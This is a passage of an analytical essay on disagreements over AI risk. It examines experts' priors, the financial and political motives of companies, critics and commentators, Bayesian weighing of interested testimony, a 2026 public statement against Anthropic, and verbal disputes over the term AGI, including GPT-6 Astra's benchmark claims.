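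A commenter under the essay suggested a simpler explanation. Hanson assumes that future AIs will have values that differ from ours, as our great-grandchildren's will. Many of his opponents expect a process that has no values and blindly optimises for some result. If so, he is asking them to welcome as descendants something they expect to have no values, and some of what he calls partiality is a disagreement about what future AIs will be like.

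### Which danger deserves attention

People who study how to control advanced AI tend to call their work safety, while those who study AI's current harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, more often call theirs ethics. Some on the ethics side, including Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, argue that focusing on existential risk diverts attention from more immediate problems.

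A critic who calls talk of extinction a "diversion" can mean several things. She may think that extinction is too unlikely to worry about, which is a forecast. She may think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, which is a causal claim and could be true even if the extinction risk were real. Or she may think that people suffering now have a stronger claim on us than people who might suffer later, which is a value judgment. A safety researcher who responds by defending his probability of doom addresses only the forecast.

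Research on expert disagreement mostly misses this split. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on the same topic, so they could easily have missed a dispute about which topic matters more. In one pair from the jobs debate, the economist Paul Krugman concluded that automation is no different in kind from past shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng that talk of controlling AGI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models classified the conclusions as incompatible but identified no premise on which the two men clashed. Krugman was discussing how fast jobs are disappearing, while Ng was discussing what deserves attention. The adversarial collaboration did not recruit an ethics camp. The finding that values play a small part therefore applies to arguments about how likely catastrophe is, and values may play a larger part in arguments about what to work on.

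"Optimist" is also a misleading label for many people on the ethics side. The roboticist Sergey Levine told Fridman that current AI is risky because it is unreliable and people misuse it, not because it is too capable. The models had to record this as optimism about existential risk and pessimism about the safety of today's systems. Many researchers hold similarly mixed views. In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

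### Bias or background belief

According to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, summarised in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people with the same prior must reach the same conclusion if they have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could read one another's forecasts for eight weeks and remained about 20 points apart. The theorem does not imply that any of them were irrational, because their priors plainly differed. One group began from how slowly the world usually changes, and the other from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones.

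Those starting points are reasonable, since each rests on a real historical pattern and nobody knows for certain which pattern advanced AI belongs to. The participants could also state the other side's case and name events that would change their minds. This counts in their favour, because people who only wanted to protect a conclusion would have found it safer not to name any such events.

For each group, one of the most informative events on the list was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6 per cent if respected alignment researchers changed their views by 2030, and at 32 per cent if they did not. Among the sceptics, the figures were 1 per cent if superforecasters changed their views and 0.02 per cent if they did not. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take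 a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible, but it works badly if the people everyone trusts are waiting for one another to change their minds. People who already fear AI are also more likely to become safety researchers, so agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Given Little's result, the size of these gaps cannot settle whether anyone is biased. A more useful check is whether people apply a commitment when it hurts their own side. Sceptics in the collaboration objected to theoretical arguments without real examples, but one argument offered for lower risk, that self-preserving AIs would want to stop anyone from building deadlier ones, is purely theoretical. Concerned participants objected that past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, but their side's appeal to the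 fate of large mammals also relies on a past frequency. Different members of a group may have made the two arguments, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the mismatches show which arguments to question. At least one concerned participant does seem to have applied evidence against their own side, lowering their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose.

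## Incentives and the argument from motive

The forecasters who argued for eight weeks had reputations to protect but comparatively little money at stake. Many people who argue about AI risk in public have both at stake, and their opponents usually mention it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column on a conservative site, begins by telling readers that they are not cynical enough, however cynical they are. The columnist then explains Amodei's proposals in terms of who would profit from them. This is an appeal to motive, an attempt to discredit a claim by pointing to what its speaker gains from it.

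### What each group stands to gain

The largest sums belong to the AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offer price, those shares were worth at least $1.9 billion. The founders own about 10 per cent of the company. Reuters valued that stake at nearly $150 billion and expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the investors who bought shares privately at the same time.

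The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. At the offer price, they would keep about $30 billion and choose where $120 billion goes, which means that much of what they stand to gain is influence.

It is unclear which way these interests bias people's views of the risk. Anthropic's shares are worth more if investors think its models are powerful, and less if they think a government will stop the company from building them. Staff also have a motive to believe that their work is justified. Fortune (2026) quoted Coxon describing his former colleagues at Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. Someone who believes this can think that AI may kill everyone and still justify being paid to build it. If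 motivated reasoning affects people inside the companies, it may have less influence on their views of the danger than on their belief that their own company has to be the one to face it.

Safety organisations need donors, and donors give more when the danger looks serious. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", so that researchers fear losing grants or jobs if they criticise the company. The funding claim looks exaggerated. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's biggest funder, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic but does not lead it. The field may still become more dependent on money from AI labs. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects newly rich lab employees to give large sums to a handful of advocacy groups, which have a strong incentive to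 protect their position.

Critics of AI have interests too. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, academics and students at Boston University, argue that writers, artists and professors accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Some of these stakes are public. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for AI that serves people and does not replace them. Matthew Butterick, who thinks talk of rogue AI distracts from realistic policy, states in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that he is co-counsel in eight copyright suits over AI. Academics can also gain from the view that AI could end the world, because it makes their research on that risk important.

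Voters judge politicians on the economy, and AI has been a major driver of recent American growth. This gives a president reason to dislike warnings about AI and his opponents reason to welcome them. Within a day of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Officials can also have more direct conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford said he would step down as chair of a British government research agency after critics objected to his new full-time job at Anthropic, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

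Commentators earn money from attention. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, asks readers to buy a subscription before he begins his case. That is normal for a newsletter, but a writer whose subscribers came for scorn would lose some of them by changing his mind. Taking a public stand also discourages writers from changing their minds, even when no money is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of a book, which would make it painful to retract. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, its two authors introduce themselves as long-standing sceptics of claims that technology leads to catastrophe, and they would find it awkward to discover an exception.

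Robin Hanson adds status as a motive. In *The Urge To Regulate*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that elites look for reasons why any big new trend might be harmful, because whoever gets the group to take control of it becomes a respected "thought-leader". He ends by suggesting decision markets, a method he helped to invent, as one way to do better, so by his own theory he would gain status too.

Both sides also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums) that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards and is not the polling firm of a similar name. These are only the opening sums,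 and it is unclear how much difference such spending makes. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that there was only weak evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that others used as a model, had swung elections. Leicht reports that heavy spending by the industry has led some candidates to avoid AI altogether.

### When a motive is evidence

Everyone in this debate has a motive for something, so pointing one out proves little. An appeal to motive is a fallacy when the critic shows only that the speaker might have a reason to make a claim, and concludes that the claim is false. Kahan's complaint about circular accusations applies to such arguments, because nobody has shown that the motive had any effect.

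Motives do matter when listeners have to take someone's word. Suppose the listener from the earlier example again starts with a probability of 20 per cent, this time that AI is seriously dangerous, and hears a warning from one of three experts. The first has nothing to gain from giving the warning, the second profits from it, and the third has to give up something valuable to give it. The probabilities in the table are invented.

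| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 20 per cent becomes | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 53 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Interested | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 23 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Warns at a cost | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71 per cent | 12 per cent |

The expert who gains by speaking is the most likely to warn a listener of a real danger, but he would probably have warned her even if there were none, so she learns almost nothing from his warning. The expert who loses by speaking stays silent half the time when the danger is real. When he does speak, she should listen, because few people would accept that loss if there were no danger. The last column shows what happens if each expert says nothing. Silence from someone who would lose by speaking is only weak reassurance, which matters if companies discourage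 their staff from talking.

An expert's motive to warn can reduce the likelihood ratio of a warning to 1, which means the warning is not evidence either way, but it does not normally push the ratio below 1. A ratio below 1 would require the expert to warn more often when there is no danger than when there is. Deciding that Amodei's warnings are pure salesmanship therefore gives a listener no evidence that AI is safe, although people who use this argument often write as if it did.

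The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose the probability that an investor in AI companies says there is no danger is 0.95 if there is none and 0.8 if there is some. His assurance then lowers a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 17.

None of this affects arguments that a listener can check for herself. Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to aviation, in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), is much the same as LeCun's comparison to turbojets, and both depend on whether people would get a second chance after a mistake with superintelligence. Ng founded the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI and earns his living from the technology, but his comparison would be exactly as good if someone with no stake in AI had made it.

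Testimony and argument often come mixed. An AI company may base a sound argument on an internal test that nobody else can repeat, and its account of that test is testimony, which deserves less trust. Interested speakers also tend to leave things out. Their motives are a good reason to look for missing evidence, but once it is found, the listener can weigh it without considering who omitted it. Kumar and colleagues separate motive from argument in this way when they discuss the critics of AI. They suggest why professors might like a bad argument, say that this does not refute it, and spend most of their essay on the argument itself.

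Coxon seems to belong in the table's bottom row, but his place there is disputed. Alexander writes that he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Bode points out that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so a large part of that equity was probably not yet his. Karpf expected him to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. If these objections raise the probability that someone like Coxon would warn of a danger that isn't real from 0.05 to 0.15, the ratio falls from 10 to about 3. His warning would still be much stronger evidence than the interested expert's.

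### The charge that the warnings are a plan

Ng says companies warn of catastrophe to get publicity, to persuade investors that their technology is powerful, and to help convince governments to "crush competition" from free models. He also warns that companies have an incentive to blame a rogue AI for harm they caused.

Left-wing critics tend to add the charge of distraction. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that the "extinction fantasy" draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), noting that armies already use AI systems to kill people. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute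 calls Anthropic's safety reputation a "veneer" and thinks the company has always neglected ordinary harms.

Right-wing critics put more weight on regulatory capture. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the radio host Erick Erickson gives the example of the U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board. The airlines it was supposed to regulate gained control of it, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier. In *S15 EP165* of his show, Erickson argued that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before Meta's open models catch up. Critics also call the plan to slow down together a cartel, because it would require rivals to coordinate. The subtitle of The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) is a demand that the companies stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended.

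David Sacks's version is the most influential because he has advised the president. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws. In September 2026 he added the challenge that the companies could simply slow down without Washington's permission. His argument has roughly this form:

1. If Amodei believed that his technology might kill everyone, he would stop building it, or at least slow down, whatever his rivals did.
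2. He has not done so.
3. He therefore wants the rules for some other reason, and the likeliest is that they would hold back competitors.

The first premise is weak. Someone who believes that a race is deadly may want everyone to slow down, yet think that dropping out alone would only give the lead to someone careless. Similarly, fishermen who ask for a quota while still fishing may sincerely believe that stocks are falling. The second premise was fairly accurate in September, and Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had earlier paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's delay is a modest sacrifice, and the company is the only source for it, but it is the kind of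 evidence Sacks had asked for.

Even if Amodei did not believe his own warnings, it would not follow that he wants to shut out rivals. His company's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of his motives. In September someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator supported the request. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft, arguing that any override should be narrow and come with a strong national standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours strict regulation, reprinted the defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replied that the draft's standard was not strong.

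According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The columnist concludes that Anthropic thinks AI should be permitted to kill up to 50 people. This is a misreading, because a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not make everything below it legal. According to Cimino's defence, the draft leaves liability under state common law in place.

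Sacks and Erickson accuse Anthropic of wanting rules so heavy that smaller firms can't bear them. The leaked draft is poor evidence for that kind of capture and fits capture through light rules much better. Mowshowitz complains that the rules were too light, and light rules would also help Anthropic's rivals. A self-interested company might still want heavy rules at one time and light rules at another.

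Whether safety rules would shut out small firms also depends on how the costs are distributed. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases Alexander as estimating that the rules would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If every developer paid an extra 2 per cent, none would gain an advantage, but a fixed cost would be a greater burden on small developers. A $10 million audit adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Amodei's proposal is for frontier companies, so it would spare most start-ups. But a rule that developers must be able to shut a model down would be harder on anyone who publishes models freely, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

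The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. METR, the best-known evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a reason to check METR's work, but they do not show that any of it is wrong. The article's other example is more worrying. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to be lenient.

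Some advocates of regulation accept that they have neglected regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want rules against extinction risk have not thought much about how capture could make that risk worse. Capture is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, a position Noah (2026) takes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. It is a reason to have no rules only if every possible regulator would be captured.

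### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered all of these charges in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave three reasons for thinking the warnings are not a corporate plot: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first premise he cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He picks the highest of several figures, as the share who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the question's wording. But even 38 per cent is far too high a share to be the result of a marketing campaign.

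Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers most often credited with inventing deep learning. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. This helps Alexander's case, since Hinton acted against his own interests by leaving a good job to say that his life's work may be a disaster. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo likewise left OpenAI and continued to warn about AI, and Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

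Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because nobody has shown that outsiders are "just as" worried. Showing that would require asking both groups the same question. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration were also outsiders, and their side stayed sceptical. But Alexander needs only the weaker claim that many people who gain nothing from the companies' success share the fear, and there is good evidence for that.

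His second premise is better documented. Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worried about how to make competing developers cooperate on safety. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it.

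These dates rule out the idea that anyone invented the fear for the stock market listings of 2026. They support Altman less than Amodei, because Altman voiced his fear only ten months before OpenAI was founded and may already have been thinking of starting an AI company. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital. People who have sincerely believed in the danger for thirteen years can still take such an opportunity. The founders also hold a second belief that suits them, that the danger is a reason to build AI themselves. The dates don't clear that belief of self-interest, because their companies exist to act on it.

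The third premise is that the plan would defeat itself, and events since September give this premise some support. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them developing more powerful models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs quote the executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. Sanders used the insiders' admissions to argue for a ban on superintelligence, and the Zeteo columnist wants to nationalise the companies.

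In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi reports that most speakers in a set of interviews about existential risk were former employees of AI companies, because the companies discourage current employees from discussing it, mainly through social pressure. He adds that the most worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. If the companies wanted to spread fear, they would presumably encourage their staff to talk.

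However, Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price. The warnings did not ruin the company, so the plan, if there was one, was less foolish than Alexander suggests. But this success does not show that the warnings helped. Before the sale, investors' estimates of a fair valuation fell from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) ties the falls to a briefing on the company's finances and a drop in technology shares, and does not mention the warnings. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably, but companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors learn little from that warning.

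*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies' leaders repeated their calls for tighter rules eleven days after the debut. If the warnings were meant to raise the share price, they might have stopped once the shares were sold. This is weak evidence against that motive, because the founders still own most of their shares and OpenAI has yet to list.

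The theories of motive also contradict one another. Jacobin's subheading presents the warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment, while Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that the leaders want to slow down because they have already spent too much. If a wish to raise more money and a wish to spend less explain a warning equally well, neither explanation has much support.

### Sincere people who chose each other

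Alexander's premises address the claim that the warnings about AI are a plot, which many critics do not make. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who give these warnings are sincere, but objects that they want power for themselves and their friends. Karpf also accepts that they are sincere, but one of his complaints about the Rationalists is that their careers, fortunes and romances all depend on fellow believers.

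Such a community could agree whatever the facts were. Suppose 1,000 people look into AI risk, and 300 become convinced if the danger is real but only 100 if it is not. Only the convinced take jobs in AI safety. A journalist who visits the field then finds everyone worried in either case, so the consensus has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The number convinced out of the original 1,000 would be informative, but nobody counted the people who were unconvinced and took other jobs.

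Selection also weakens warnings that require a personal sacrifice. Such a warning shows only that the speaker believes it. In the table, only 5 per cent of the experts would make that sacrifice to warn of a danger that did not exist. If a close community can persuade a quarter of its members to do so, the ratio falls from 10 to 2. Alexander's best document, the 2013 debate, shows that Amodei was worried long before he had anything to sell, but it even supports Karpf's case here, because it also shows that Amodei was already arguing about the danger with Yudkowsky.

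But selection explains Hinton's and Bengio's warnings much less well. Both were famous in their field for decades before they began to warn, and they had every reason to think well of their work. Grace and colleagues sampled researchers by their conference papers, not their opinions about safety, though worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Selection also operates among people who dismiss the danger. Someone who finds new technology alarming is unlikely to become a venture capitalist, so when an investor's colleagues all laugh at "doomers", their agreement mostly reflects who becomes an investor.

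### The charge that industry drives the backlash

Safety advocates have their own theory about their opponents' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, suggests that an industry campaign is supporting the backlash against people who warn about AI. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets criticizing these people. He sorted posts from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future.

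The ties are real and worth knowing about, but Johnston's search cannot show how much of the backlash they explain. He looked for accounts that promoted a particular story and then checked who ran them. Without a random sample of everyone who criticised the warnings, he cannot say what share had industry links. The timing is also ambiguous, because more than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, and those who disagreed would have said so that week whether or not they were paid. Supporters of AI safety became louder at the same time, and Johnston does not take this as a sign that somebody was directing them.

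Alexander's first two questions apply here too. Johnston names several critics with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype. And many investors who oppose AI rules disliked regulation long before there was a super PAC to fund. If unaffiliated believers and old convictions count against the theory that warnings are a corporate plot, they also count against the theory that wealthy interests created the backlash. Messages that arranged posts in advance, or payments for particular posts, would be much better evidence of a campaign. Without them, Johnston has shown only that those interests amplify the backlash.

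### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which now has more than 1,000 signatories. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," it reads, as Mint reported in *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it. Sacks makes the last charge too, though most of the people behind the statement want AI development to slow down.

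A reader who wanted to dismiss the statement could easily find motives behind it. The signatories include co-founders of Hugging Face and of xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development and so has reason to oppose a company that wants to slow it. The Center for AI Safety competes with other safety groups for money and attention, and it chose to release its statement on the day that would bring it the most of both. But if the centre is right that Anthropic's leaders fund most of the field, safety researchers who signed put their funding at risk, and their signatures deserve extra weight. If the centre is wrong about the funding, those researchers risked less by signing.

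The charges can be checked without settling any of this. In February, Anthropic did remove its commitment to pause on its own. In its filing for the listing, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, which supports the charge that it is pursuing AI that improves AI. Reading the letters and amendments could show whether it tried to weaken bills in California and New York, as alleged. The headline claim that Anthropic is "not safe" is harder to assess. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter is not a technical test of the company's models. "Not safe" could also mean less safe than its rivals, less safe than it promised to be, or not safe enough to continue. The first would be hard to defend with this evidence, while the second has a good deal of support. The third depends on how much risk a person thinks anyone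 may impose on everyone else.

Mint reported that the statement united people who otherwise disagree about how fast AI should advance. Like the experts outside the companies in Alexander's argument, the signatories have such different interests that no single motive explains why they all took the same position. Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, signed too. But people can agree on a short sentence for incompatible reasons, and some may have signed because they think Anthropic is reckless and others because they think it is sanctimonious.

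### Changing the names

A simple way to test an appeal to motive is to ask whether one would accept the same argument against one's own side. Someone who thinks METR's work is worthless because of who funded it should think the same of a study of AI's benefits paid for by Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone who ignores artists because AI threatens their income should also ignore investors when regulation threatens theirs.

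Alexander is not quite consistent about motive. After arguing at length that Amodei's fortune does not explain his warnings, he mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, the third inventor of deep learning, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". He plainly means the reader to infer that the company explains LeCun's lack of worry. But LeCun held his view before he had the company, and Alexander accepts that defence in Amodei's case.

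The Hot Air columnist fails more clearly, because he quotes the six-week delay in an article arguing that Amodei acts for gain but doesn't let it affect his conclusion. If racing ahead shows greed and slowing down shows cunning, no behaviour could count in Amodei's favour. Some safety advocates reason the same way about OpenAI, treating a release as recklessness and a pause as public relations.

The test allows more suspicion of some people than of others. Founders whose stakes average about $21 billion have more reason to deceive themselves than a professor who has to redesign an essay question, so their unsupported claims should count for less. Butterick discloses his eight lawsuits near the top of his essay, which makes it easy for readers to take his interest into account. Johnston concedes near the beginning of his essay that safety groups are also well funded and that any powerful interest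 group deserves scepticism.

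## When the parties mean different things by the same word

Because "safe" has several meanings, two people who agree about everything Anthropic has done could still argue about whether it is "a safe AI company". This is a verbal dispute, which would end if both sides used the word in the same sense. In the AI debate, "AGI" causes the most trouble of this kind. It means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people don't agree on an exact definition.

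### Banning the word

William James gave the classic example in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means, and once people agree on a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. He does go round it if the phrase means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

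The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more exact account in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The same sentence can therefore be the subject of a verbal dispute or a factual one. Two people have a factual dispute over "the man walked round the squirrel" if they agree that he walked round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

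People often cannot define the words they use, and the guests in the podcast study left many of their definitions unstated, so comparing definitions is seldom a practical way to find a verbal dispute. Chalmers's test does not need definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Ask the parties for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. It is part of the original dispute if settling it, either way, would lead reasonable people to settle the original.
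3. If they find such a sentence, they should argue about that. If they cannot, the dispute was probably only about the word.

If the new sentence contains another ambiguous word, they ban that too. When the parties have offered rival definitions, Chalmers suggests numbering them. One person's meaning becomes "AGI-1" and the other's "AGI-2", and they can then see whether they disagree about anything that either term describes.

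Yudkowsky recommends much the same exercise in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, where he applies it to the term "Artificial Intelligence". He suspects that people who use the term comfortably together would describe very different expectations if they had to avoid words like "computers" or "think". The test can therefore also reveal a disagreement hidden by a shared word.

### What may be left

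Once the parties explain what they mean by the word, sometimes they have nothing left to disagree about, as in William James's example of whether a man circling a tree goes around a squirrel that keeps to the opposite side of the trunk. In other cases, a factual question remains. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model "escaped" from a test may find that one believes it contacted an outside server and the other doesn't, which they can check.

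The parties may also be arguing about how people ought to use the word. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) begins with a case from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who use "good" as a general term of praise, as he does, but for very different people and actions. He and the cannibals may not mean the same thing by the word, yet they plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell explain such cases as metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers negotiate over how to use a word. The speakers rarely do this openly. *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell) describes them as arguing implicitly, each using the word in his own way. Chalmers reads the astronomers' argument about Pluto similarly. They agreed about Pluto itself and had to decide whether defining "planet" to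 include it would serve science and culture better than excluding it.

A dispute about usage has consequences when a law, contract or policy depends on the word. Suppose a law requires anyone who builds AGI to admit government inspectors. Two lawyers agree about everything a certain model can do, but disagree about whether it is AGI. The outcome determines whether its builder must let the inspectors in. Asking what AGI really is would help neither lawyer much, because a court would look at the wording and purpose of the law. A legislature could ask which definition would best cover the systems it is worried about.

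Words with strong associations can matter even when no law mentions them. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism". When a community applies either word to an act, its attitude to the act changes. "AGI" has a similar but milder effect, because technology companies have spent years describing it as the prize.

Negotiation over what words should mean does not explain every dispute about values, though. Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about values. The missionary in Hare's example could let the cannibals decide what "good" means and still object to cannibalism.

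### Has AGI been achieved?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company claimed that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the test ARC-AGI-3, and full marks on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

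Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered within hours. He objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). Huang does have one, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but the missing definition is the more useful complaint, because nobody can check the claim without one. Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), so Astra cannot have been the model that brought it, unless Huang had changed what he meant by AGI.

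The first step of Chalmers's test is to ban "AGI", along with "general intelligence" and "human-level AI". The next is to see which claims about Astra the parties still dispute.

The parties can quickly settle one apparent conflict, over Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, by checking how each score was produced. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test), where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long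 sessions. The Standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures Astra's performance with OpenAI's own features.

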